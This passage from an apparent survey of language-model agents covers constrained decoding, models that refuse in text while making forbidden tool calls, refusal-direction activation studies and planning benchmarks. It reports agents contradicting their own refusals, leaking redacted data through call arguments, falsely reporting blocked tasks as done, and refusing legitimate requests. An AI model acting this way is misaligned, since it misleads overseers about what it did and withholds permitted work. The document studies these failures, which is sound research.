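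Another task required two calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B only searched, with or without the constraint, because the schema allowed a list with a single call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under one of the constraint programs and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's score for function calls checked whether the required arguments were present, not whether they made sense. With only 14 tasks, each one changes a model's validity by seven points, so the examples are more informative than the averages.

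Lee and colleagues found much larger gains on RoTBench, where some of the small models often broke the required format. Their constraint limited each model to a closed list of tool names and a fixed JSON layout. The last column comes from a second test, MetaTool, in which none of the listed tools fits and the right answer is "None". All numbers are percentages, first without and then with the constraint.

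| Model | Right tool | Right parameters | Correctly chose "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 → 65.7 | 7.6 → 16.2 | 83.6 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 → 78.1 | 20.0 → 31.4 | 78.3 → 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2 → 62.9 | 20.0 → 20.0 | 43.6 → 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 → 64.8 | 17.1 → 16.2 | 53.5 → 66.2 |

The two Qwen models improved far more than the two Llama models at choosing a tool. Gains in filling in the tool's parameters were smaller for every model, and the Llama models had none. The JSON layout accepted any object as the tool's input, so the constraint did little to guide how the models filled in the parameters.

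Dang and Ermon's results also fit this pattern. They worked with diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once, so masking each position separately isn't enough. If only a decimal number is valid, both "1." and ".1" are possible, and a model that chooses each character independently can write "..". Their method samples whole paths through the automaton instead. On one group of BFCL tasks, it raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model picked its most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it drew tokens at random.

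### When a valid schema makes the answer worse

Enforcing a schema can also make tool calls less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to schedule a meeting. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, all of the model's calls fitted the schema and 91.5% were correct. When constrained decoding enforced the same schema, all still fitted, but only 48% were correct. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the constrained model booked 180 minutes. The date, time, attendee and topic were right, and a calendar program would have accepted the call.

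The constraint had no format errors to fix in this test, so the whole loss in accuracy came from the content. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the duration was wrong. Something seems to have gone badly wrong with that field for this model and schema, so the result is weak evidence that constraints usually halve accuracy. The Llama and Mistral models that Verma tested lost no accuracy under similar conditions.

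Ray also ran a broader test of three small models on arithmetic, logic and other short puzzles. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11%. The practical loss was smaller, because many of the correct answers given without the constraint came in JSON that software couldn't use. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell from 12% to 11%.

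The change in the kind of error may matter more to developers than the change in the total. A malformed call produces an error message that the software can log and the agent can respond to. In Ray's broader test, the share of outputs that fitted the schema but were wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, yet a dashboard that counts parsing errors would show none.

### How a list of tools can remove the option of calling none

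Sometimes the right response is to call no tool. A customer who asks whether the shop sells gift cards needs a written answer, and none of the four functions can help. This differs from refusing a harmful request, where a suitable tool may exist but the agent shouldn't use it.

A closed list of function names can prevent the model from declining to make a call. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability to answering in words and 5% to starting a call. If the schema requires a function name, the mask removes the option of answering in words and rescales the 5% to 100%. The model then makes a valid call to one of the four functions, even if none of them is suitable.

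Lee and colleagues added "None" to the list of tools as a remedy, but Qwen2.5-3B still chose it correctly only 60.9% of the time, down from 83.6% without the constraint. They suggest that the list biases the model towards naming a tool. This bias doesn't apply to small models in general, since Qwen2.5-7B was unaffected and both Llama models became much better at declining to call a tool.

Lee (2026), who was not part of that group, used a more careful design to look for the cause in *Repair, Not Improvement*. A constraint on tool names limits which tokens the model can write and also leaves no room for an explanation. Lee separated these two effects by giving three small Qwen3 models the same prompts under three conditions. The model could write up to 256 tokens in the first, had to stop after one line in the second, and in the third had both to stop after one line and to choose from a list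 of ten tools and "None". The test used 200 requests in English and Korean, each in one version where a listed tool fitted and one where none did.

Compared with free writing, the full constraint clearly made models worse at declining to call a tool in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points. It clearly made them better in none of the six. When a tool was needed, the constraint helped in all six.

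The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, show why the middle condition matters. In Korean, stopping after one line lowered its rate of correctly declining by 20 points, and adding the list raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free writing with the full constraint would have shown a loss of half a point and missed both effects. In English, adding the list to the one-line limit raised the model's rate of choosing the right tool from 16.5% to 43%, but lowered its rate of correctly declining from 59% to 35.5%.

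Lee also found that in 545 of 698 cases where the constraint turned a wrong answer into a correct "None", the model's original output contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the constraint repairs the output and doesn't improve the model's judgment. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, so the effects may not be the same size in the models that companies use for customer service.

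Developers can avoid some of this by applying the schema only after the model writes the tag that opens a call, so the model still decides whether to call a tool. Applying a schema to the entire output can also prevent calls. Lee describes work by another group in which a JSON schema stopped models from calling tools altogether because it never allowed the bracket that opens the tag.

Even without a closed list, models differ widely in how well they decline requests that need no tool. In Verma's BFCL test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B made correct calls about equally often, but Llama declined 79% of these requests and Mistral only 46%. A fourth model appeared to decline 97.5%, but the scoring program couldn't read its format and had counted real calls as no call, so Verma left it out of the comparison.

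### Reasoning before the constraint applies

Defenders of constrained decoding can reply that the damage comes from applying it at the wrong time or to the wrong model. SmolLM2-1.7B, one of the small models in Ray's broader test, was so bad at writing JSON unaided that constrained decoding made it more accurate. For models that can write JSON unaided, Ray recommends letting them reason freely and constraining only the final answer.

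In Ray's meeting test, a version of this approach kept the full 91.5% accuracy. But the program only repackaged answers that the model had already written without a constraint, so accuracy could hardly have fallen. Qi's experiments are a better test because the model reasoned first and then wrote a new call. When the call reached the function's name, Qi's software compared the total probability of each name on the list and inserted the most likely one. The model then wrote the arguments freely.

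| Reasoning before the call | Qwen2.5-1.5B, free | Qwen2.5-1.5B, name forced | Qwen2.5-7B, free | Qwen2.5-7B, name forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 47.5% | 40.5% | 58.5% |
| 32 tokens | 64.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 63.5% |
| 256 tokens | 25.0% | 58.0% | 18.0% | 33.5% |

A little reasoning helped both models under the constraint, mainly by improving their choice of function. Without a constraint, the smaller model's rate of wrong choices fell from 30.5% of tasks to 1.5% after 32 tokens of reasoning. The model had usually selected the right function by the time the software forced it to name one.

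The larger model, however, did much better with 32 tokens of reasoning and no constraint. Qi found that all of its failures with a forced name were in the arguments, which were sometimes malformed text or the start of an unrelated conversation. Qi attributes this to the model having to continue from an inserted name it hadn't written. That explanation is plausible but untested, and it applies more to inserting a name than to token-by-token masking.

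Qi got 83% from the same model by ending the prompt with "Function:", so that the model named a function before it wrote the call. The method needed no access to probabilities, and none of the final calls named a function that wasn't on the list.

Long reasoning hurt both models, and the constraint was most useful there. With 256 tokens of reasoning, the smaller model began to abandon good choices. In 18% of tasks it called a function that did not exist, such as photosynthesis.process in a task about the weather.

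## When a model refuses in words but makes the call

An agent can write a refusal and make a tool call in the same run. The user reads the message, while the developer's software executes the call without checking it against the message.

Suppose a man asks the shop's agent to send a neighbour's order to his own address, which the shop forbids. The agent's text and calls can combine in four ways.

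| Text | Forbidden call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | The agent says it can't change other people's orders, and the neighbour gets the parcel |
| Refusal | Yes | The agent sends the same message, but the man gets the parcel |
| No refusal | Yes | The agent confirms the change, and the man gets the parcel |
| No refusal | No | The agent asks for the order number, or reports a change it never made |

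Somebody who reads only the agent's messages can't tell a full refusal from a refusal with a call.

Developers have mostly taught models to refuse by rewarding written refusals. This makes sentences such as "I can't help with that" more likely, but it may not make the model less likely to start a tool call, because the training examples may not contain any calls. Training on text could still affect calls, since the same network produces both.

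### The GAP benchmark

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted how often models both refused a request in words and made a forbidden call. They tested six models in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each field had four or five simulated tools, seven scenarios with requests for forbidden data and two with legitimate requests.

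Every scenario ran separately under three system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A neutral prompt did not mention safety, a safety-reinforced prompt instructed the model to check authorisation before any call, and a tool-encouraging prompt instructed it to call tools proactively. With repeats and other variations, this produced 17,420 usable runs.

Fixed rules identified forbidden calls by the function name and, in some fields, the arguments. A run counted as a refusal if its final message matched a phrase on a list of refusal phrases and contained none of the personal data planted in the tools' results. The percentages in the table are based on about 756 runs per model and prompt.

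| Model | Forbidden call, safety prompt | Refusal and call, safety prompt | Forbidden call, tool-encouraging prompt | Refusal and call, tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 26 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 7 | 84 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43 | 5 | 76 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62 | 7 | 50 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36 | 6 | 75 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 40 | 4 | 85 | 8 |

Even with the safety prompt, the six models produced 219 runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call. Nearly half of these, 108, came from the legal scenarios.

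A conditional rate shows how far a reader can trust a refusal:

P(forbidden call | refusal) = runs with both / all runs with a refusal

With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, a rate of 79.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 7.2%, and the other four models were between 34% and 53%. With the safety prompt, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

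GPT-5.2 sometimes applied a privacy rule to its message, replacing personal data with "[REDACTED]", but included the real values in the arguments of its tool call.

### Why a rate of zero does not show safety

A model that never refuses can't combine a refusal with a forbidden call, so it scores zero on this measure however many forbidden calls it makes. DeepSeek's results were close to this with the tool-encouraging prompt. Only 1% of its runs combined the two, the lowest share of any model, but half contained a forbidden call.

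A model can also score well by avoiding tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, Claude avoided forbidden calls only 24% of the time, compared with 11% to 15% for the other five models. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgment.

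That conclusion is too strong. When a request seeks only forbidden data, the right response is to make no call, so leaving out those runs removes Claude's best decisions. Researchers need to know whether the same model uses its tools for legitimate requests to settle the question.

Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) ran a small test in *Lumen-bench* of whether models avoid harmful actions only because they are reluctant to use tools. They gave 30 models harmful workplace requests in five languages, and paired 11 of the requests with legitimate tasks that needed the same tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its legitimate runs and took no harmful action in the paired harmful ones, so a general reluctance to use tools doesn't explain its restraint there.

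### Refusals that come after the call

The GAP scoring program read only the final message, written after the last call, so the scores don't show that models refuse and act at the same time. A model may have looked up a record, seen that it was private and declined to pass it on. The lookup can still be a breach, but it is less serious than handing over the data.

Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility but consider it hard to attribute a case to exploration when the model made only one forbidden call and stopped, as it did in 167 of the 219 cases. However, one exploratory lookup followed by a refusal would leave the same record.

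In a third of the study's runs, software blocked forbidden calls and notified the model. If the model then wrote "I cannot access those records", it might only have been reporting the block, but the phrase would count as a refusal. The software also removed personal data from the tools' results, so more final messages could count as refusals.

About 1,000 runs across all three prompts contained both a refusal and a forbidden call, judging from the published percentages. Only 511 of these came from the two thirds of runs without blocking, so roughly half came from the third with blocking. Because the 79.3% figure includes blocked runs, it may overstate how often GPT-5.2 contradicted itself when its calls were not blocked.

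Two other studies provide evidence that doesn't depend on the final message. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models a tool that fetches a web page. Of the calls the models made for harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. The rate ranged from 0% for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had only simulated a search for privileged legal files and would not execute it. The log contained a complete call with the option for privileged files switched on. The call may have been only a demonstration, but software that runs every well-formed call would have run it.

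### Regex scoring and simulated tools

GAP's phrase list for detecting refusals is a set of regular expressions (regexes), which match fixed patterns of text. GPT-5.2 served as a second judge on a subset of runs and agreed with the regexes 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the regexes had missed a refusal.

Cartagena and Teixeira therefore regard their rates as conservative. They are right about the number of runs with both a refusal and a call, but not necessarily about the conditional rate. If the regexes mostly missed refusals in runs without a forbidden call, the true conditional rate is lower than the published one.

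The rules for forbidden calls also mistakenly flagged some runs on the legitimate scenarios: 3.8% overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's, partly because DeepSeek requested more data than it needed.

GAP's simulated tools returned their data in response to any request. A real system might have required a login or rejected the request, so the scores measure attempts rather than damage. Bonás and colleagues came closer to measuring effects by replaying their models' calls in a simulated company with job candidates, files and medical records. In 69% of the cases their judge labelled as a refusal or objection with a harmful call, something in the simulated company changed.

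### Whether blocking deters attempts

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested whether models make fewer forbidden calls when software blocks those calls. None of the six models showed a significant difference between runs with blocking and runs without monitoring, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 to 13 percentage points.

Blocking had almost no chance to deter attempts in this design. The system prompt included instructions for handling a denied call, but it was the same with and without blocking, so a model had no sign that blocking was on until the software denied a forbidden call. By then the run already counted as an attempt. A fairer test would count further attempts after the first denial. Cartagena and Teixeira leave that for later work, but they report that after a denial some models stopped, some tried other tools, and a few reported completing tasks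 that the software had blocked.

Checks that block calls before they run can still prevent harm without changing the model's behaviour. With the neutral prompt, blocking and redaction reduced the share of runs that exposed personal data after a forbidden call by 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7.

### Requests refused in chat but not with tools

A model's refusals in chat may not predict its behaviour as an agent. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compared the two settings in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Two models broke no rules when they could only write, but their violation rates reached 85% when they had tools and the same rules.

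Gupta and colleagues used 2,304 prompts, half harmful and half benign. Each request came in three versions: chat without tools, normal use with tools, and use with tools under added pressure. Their main measure is the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. Unlike GAP, this measure compares separate runs, so the model may not have refused in the run where it made the unsafe call.

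The table gives percentages for normal tool use. The last column follows arithmetically from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 23 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 24 |
| Command R7B | 67 | 10 | 14 |

The third column would contain only zeros if every chat refusal carried over to tool calls, and the last two columns would match if chat refusals had no predictive value. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call when it had refused the request in chat, but for Qwen a refusal made little difference. Under added pressure, Qwen made unsafe calls for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

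Command R7B's rate is low partly because it made few tool calls. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

These differences don't come from tool access alone, because the tool versions of the prompts named particular tools and the chat versions did not. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these influences by changing the set-up in steps. Telling eight open-weight models that they were agents, without giving them tools, had little consistent effect. Showing them the relevant tools while still asking for a written answer reduced refusals in all eight.

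An explicit instruction to use the tools reduced refusals further. The total drop from ordinary chat ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma 4 12B to 84.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusal rate fell from 94% to 10%. However, refusals were measured differently in the two settings. A model judge identified them in chat, while a program checked for the harmful call when tools were present.

### The refusal signal inside the model

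Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. At one layer, they averaged the activations for harmful chat requests, did the same for benign ones, and took the difference:

r = (mean for harmful requests − mean for benign requests) / length of that difference

The result is a direction r in the space of activations. Gupta and colleagues measure how far a prompt's activations extend along r just before the model generates its first token, and they call this measurement the refusal signal.

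The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in every model except Llama. In all five models, a weak signal predicted unsafe calls. If you picked one unsafe run and one safe run at random, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether the weaker signal caused the calls, the researchers restored it to its level in chat. This removed 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R7B and 90% in Gemma, though the last two had few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the corrected runs, the model made no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore affects whether a model makes a call more than whether that call is safe.

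The name "refusal signal" fits some of these models better than others. Removing the direction made Command R7B, Mistral and Llama refuse less often in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often.

Rodríguez and colleagues built a direction in much the same way but interpreted it as a measure of harm. A direction learned from chat still separated harmful from benign requests when tools were present, so the models still had that information. But at the same measured level of harm, they refused far less readily with tools, especially when the level was low.

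They also found that tools shifted the activations about as much along random directions as along the harm direction. The weaker signal that Gupta and colleagues observed may therefore partly reflect a general change in activations between chat and tool prompts. This isn't certain, because the only model in both studies, Llama 3.1 70B, was the one whose signal didn't weaken. Neither study traces the gap to a particular stage of training.

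Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that text and tool calls come from partly separate decision processes, and that safety training mainly affects the one for text. The internal evidence fits a partial separation, but the activations that influence written refusals also influence calls in some models.

### Whether training on text refusals carries over

Nawal and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by training on text alone. They fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tools or tool calls. They then counted how often each model fetched a web page for 296 new harmful requests, and for benign requests to summarise the same pages.

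| Model | Calls for harmful requests, before → after | Calls for benign requests, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% → 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% → 0% | 0% |

Training on written refusals clearly carried over to tool calls in Llama 3.1, Hermes and Mistral Nemo. These models called the tool 20 to 62 points less often for harmful requests and still used it for nearly all benign ones. In Llama 3.2, some of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to use the tool. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using it entirely, and Qwen produced repeated tool-call tokens, so their results provide little evidence about refusals.

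A complete separation between text and calls can't explain the three clear successes. But each model had only one training run, and all seven have 12 billion parameters or fewer. The tool could only read pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would stop a payment or a deletion.

Preventing the call doesn't always prevent the harm. Before the extra training, Mistral 7B rarely fetched a page for a harmful request, but 64.5% of its answers without a call were harmful.

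### Whether newer models narrow the gap

In tests by Bonás and colleagues, three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, made no calls that could have carried out a harmful request, in 6,480 runs each. Across all 30 models, 8.57% of the runs with such calls also included a refusal or objection. Llama 4 Scout had the highest rate, at 50%, and several models had none.

These rates are rough because a small human check found that only about two thirds of the cases the judge model gave this label were labeled correctly. They also don't show that GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.2, because Bonás and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.2 and their scenarios differed from those in GAP.

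*SEAM* (2026) reports results for newer agents that operate a computer through its screen. Claude Opus 5.5 completed none of the harmful tasks, and in 90.3% of runs it stopped and named the risk. It completed 78.4% of the matching harmless tasks, though it stopped with a warning in 16% of those runs. GPT-6.1-sol, set to high effort, completed 0.2% of the harmful tasks, but this is weak evidence of safety because it did not finish 94.7% of those runs or 74.7% of the harmless ones.

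Anthropic reports a similar trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5 in its coding agent. On cybersecurity tests, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Recent open-weight models still often fail to fully refuse harmful requests. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), four such models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, each fully refused between 58% and 72% of 194 openly malicious requests to an agent. They almost never refused harmless requests.

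## What makes a plan valid, and how well models now plan

The six conditions for a correct tool call apply to one call at a time, so they can't show whether a sequence of calls works. Planning research defines exactly when a sequence works, and a program can check whether a plan meets that definition, so researchers can measure how well a model plans without relying on human judgment.

### The formal definition

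Classical planning deals with systems that have known rules and in which an action always has the same effect in the same state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use its standard definition. A planning task Π has five parts:

Π = (S, A, γ, s₀, G)

S is the set of states the system can be in, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the start state and G is the set of goal states. The transition function γ takes a state and an action and gives the next state. It is a partial function, so it may be undefined for some pairs of state and action. An action is applicable in a state only if γ is defined for that pair, which is how the definition represents preconditions.

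With one order and two addresses, the shop has four states. In this table of γ, a dash marks an action that isn't applicable.

| State | hold_order | change_address | release_order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending, old address (start) | Held, old address | – | – |
| Held, old address | – | Held, new address | Pending, old address |
| Held, new address | – | Held, new address | Pending, new address |
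| Pending, new address (goal) | Held, new address | – | – |

The fourth tool, find_order, is applicable in every state and changes nothing.

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is executable if every action is applicable in the state that the earlier actions have produced:

s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) has a value for every t from 1 to T

An executable plan is valid if its last state s_T belongs to G. A task is solvable if it has at least one valid plan. The sequence find, hold, change is executable but not valid, because it ends with the order on hold.

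By this definition, the shortest valid plan in the shop is hold, change, release. The definition assumes whoever makes the plan already knows the start state, but the shop's agent has to call find_order to learn the order number.

Each additional order multiplies the number of states by four, so a shop with ten orders has 4¹⁰ states, or about a million. Planners, programs that search for valid plans, can't examine every state of a large task. Many estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising states first.

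### Writing the task in PDDL

Nobody could write out γ for a million states by hand. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation in planning research, instead describes each action once, by its preconditions and effects. A domain file contains the actions, and a task file contains the objects, the start state and the goal. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) includes a complete domain file for a block-stacking puzzle. In the same style, two of the shop's actions and the customer's start state and goal look like this:

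```
(:action hold-order
  :parameters (?order)
  :precondition (pending ?order)
  :effect (and (not (pending ?order)) (held ?order)))

(:action change-address
  :parameters (?order ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (held ?order) (address ?order ?from))
  :effect (and (not (address ?order ?from)) (address ?order ?to)))

(:init (pending order48213) (address order48213 old-house))
(:goal (and (pending order48213) (address order48213 mill-lane)))
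```

Words that start with a question mark are variables, so one description of hold-order covers every order in the warehouse. A "not" in an effect removes a fact from the state. The PDDL version of change-address has an extra parameter for the old address so that the effect can remove that address.

### How a validator checks a plan

A validator simulates a plan without touching the real system. The standard one for PDDL is VAL, which Richard Howey and Derek Long described in 2003. The procedure is short:

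1. Set the current state to the start state.
2. Read the next action. If the action or one of its objects doesn't exist, stop and report an error.
3. Compare the action's preconditions with the current state. If one is false, stop and report the step and the false precondition.
4. Apply the effects to get the new current state, and go back to step 2 if any actions remain.
5. After the last action, check whether the current state satisfies the goal.

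For the plan find, hold, change, release, every check succeeds.

| Step | Action | Status it needs | Current status | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_order | Any | Pending | Pending, old address |
| 2 | hold_order | Pending | Pending | Held, old address |
| 3 | change_address | Held | Held | Held, new address |
| 4 | release_order | Held | Held | Pending, new address |

The final state satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid. If hold and change are swapped, the validator stops at the second action.

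| Step | Action | Status it needs | Current status | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_order | Any | Pending | Pending, old address |
| 2 | change_address | Held | Pending | None: the plan fails here |

The validator reports that step 2 failed because the order was not on hold. It doesn't check the last two actions, so correcting the first failure can expose another. If the agent adds hold_order before change_address and leaves the rest alone, the plan becomes find, hold, change, hold, release, which fails at step 4 because the order is already on hold.

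### Why the wording of a plan can't settle its validity

The valid plan and the swapped one contain the same four calls with the same arguments, so a check that looks at each call separately gives both plans the same result. Only four of the 24 possible orders are valid, and they differ only in the position of find_order.

Validity also depends on facts that aren't in the plan. If a warehouse worker puts the order on hold before the agent starts, the plan "find, hold, change, release" fails at step 2, because hold_order needs a pending order. The shorter plan "find, change, release", which fails when the order is pending, becomes valid. If a courier has collected the parcel and none of the tools works on a shipped order, the task has no valid plan.

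A validator can only apply the rules in its PDDL files. If the shop's developers forget to include the rule that customers may change only their own orders, VAL will accept a plan that redirects a neighbour's parcel.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

In 2024, *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues) reported that on average only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 wrote were executable and reached the goal. It argued that language models cannot plan by themselves and instead retrieve something that resembles a plan.

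Their best evidence came from changing the names in Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot arm moves blocks one at a time to build a given stack. Without an example in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of 600 tasks and GPT-4o solved 35.5%. When the actions and objects had misleading names, neither model solved any. The new names don't change which plans work, and they don't affect a classical planner.

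Kambhampati and colleagues also explained why other researchers believed that models could plan. Planning requires both knowledge about actions and the ability to assemble them into a sequence in which no step prevents a later one from working. A model that has only the knowledge can write a good "wedding plan" that nobody intends to execute step by step. A plan for a machine can look equally reasonable but fail when executed.

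They also argued on theoretical grounds that a system which takes constant time to produce each token can't be reasoning in a principled way. This argument has less force against reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before answering, because these models can use more tokens, and so more computation, on harder tasks.

Early reasoning models did better. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode each solved 63.4%. Goebel and Zips couldn't rule out that the models had seen these problems and their solutions in training.

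Execution fidelity is the share of planned actions that could be carried out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode solved as many problems as o1, but its execution fidelity was only 51.1%, compared with 73.4% for o1. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest fidelity, at 13.9%.

### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

The strongest evidence against the 2024 claim comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they have since extended to models from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. The tasks were much larger than those in earlier tests of language models. Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a common benchmark, have at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. The new ones had up to 477 blocks, and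 some plans exceeded 1,000 steps.

Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. Two of them, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had won tracks of the 2023 competition. The third, LAMA, is an older planner that researchers often use for comparison.

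Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string and repeated the test. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| System | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
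| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the general claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for an elevator problem.

Gemini's lead over the best planner is less secure, because it depends on the choice of domains. The language models did especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Spanner, where a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts, Gemini solved 45 and Scorpion Maidu 30. Removing either domain alone would have given Scorpion Maidu the higher total. In Rovers, which requires coordinating several planetary vehicles, Scorpion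 Maidu solved 31 tasks and Gemini 16.

Random names lowered the score of every language model that had solved any tasks. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solved tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6%. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from its structure alone. It consistently recognised four of the domains and never recognised the other four, but this made little difference to its score. With random names, the number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

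The language models needed far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single task with random names. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy than the classical planners.

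The language models also don't guarantee that a plan is valid, or that they will find a plan when one exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks that kept their original names. When a classical planner fails, it usually runs out of time or memory and returns nothing. A language model may return a complete plan that doesn't work, and users need a validator to find out.

One alternative is to have the model only translate the request into PDDL and let a planner solve it. According to *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeed at this nearly every time in most classical settings, although the translation doesn't always match the intended problem.

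The test by Corrêa and colleagues also gave the models every action's exact preconditions and effects, which an agent may not have. If the shop's tool descriptions didn't mention that an address change requires a hold, the agent would have to learn this from an error message.

### Whether the plans are as short as possible

Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, even one with unnecessary steps. Such steps can matter in practice. In the shop, the plan "hold, release, hold, change, release" is valid, but the warehouse might pack the parcel with its old label after the unnecessary first release.

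Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. The researchers work at Google DeepMind. They used Blocksworld tasks in which certain goal blocks, each in a different tower, had to form one new tower. For these tasks the shortest length follows from a formula:

shortest length = Σ 2 × d(b) + 2 × (n − 1)

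Here d(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and n is the number of goal blocks. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does moving a goal block onto the new tower. The lowest goal block stays where it is. If three goal blocks have 4, 2 and 1 blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 2 = 18 actions.

Gemini found the shortest possible plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA failed or produced increasingly long plans on tasks with about 25 or more goal blocks. A* with a standard heuristic, a planner that guarantees the shortest plan, solved none of the tasks. However, the planners had only 60 seconds per task, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes.

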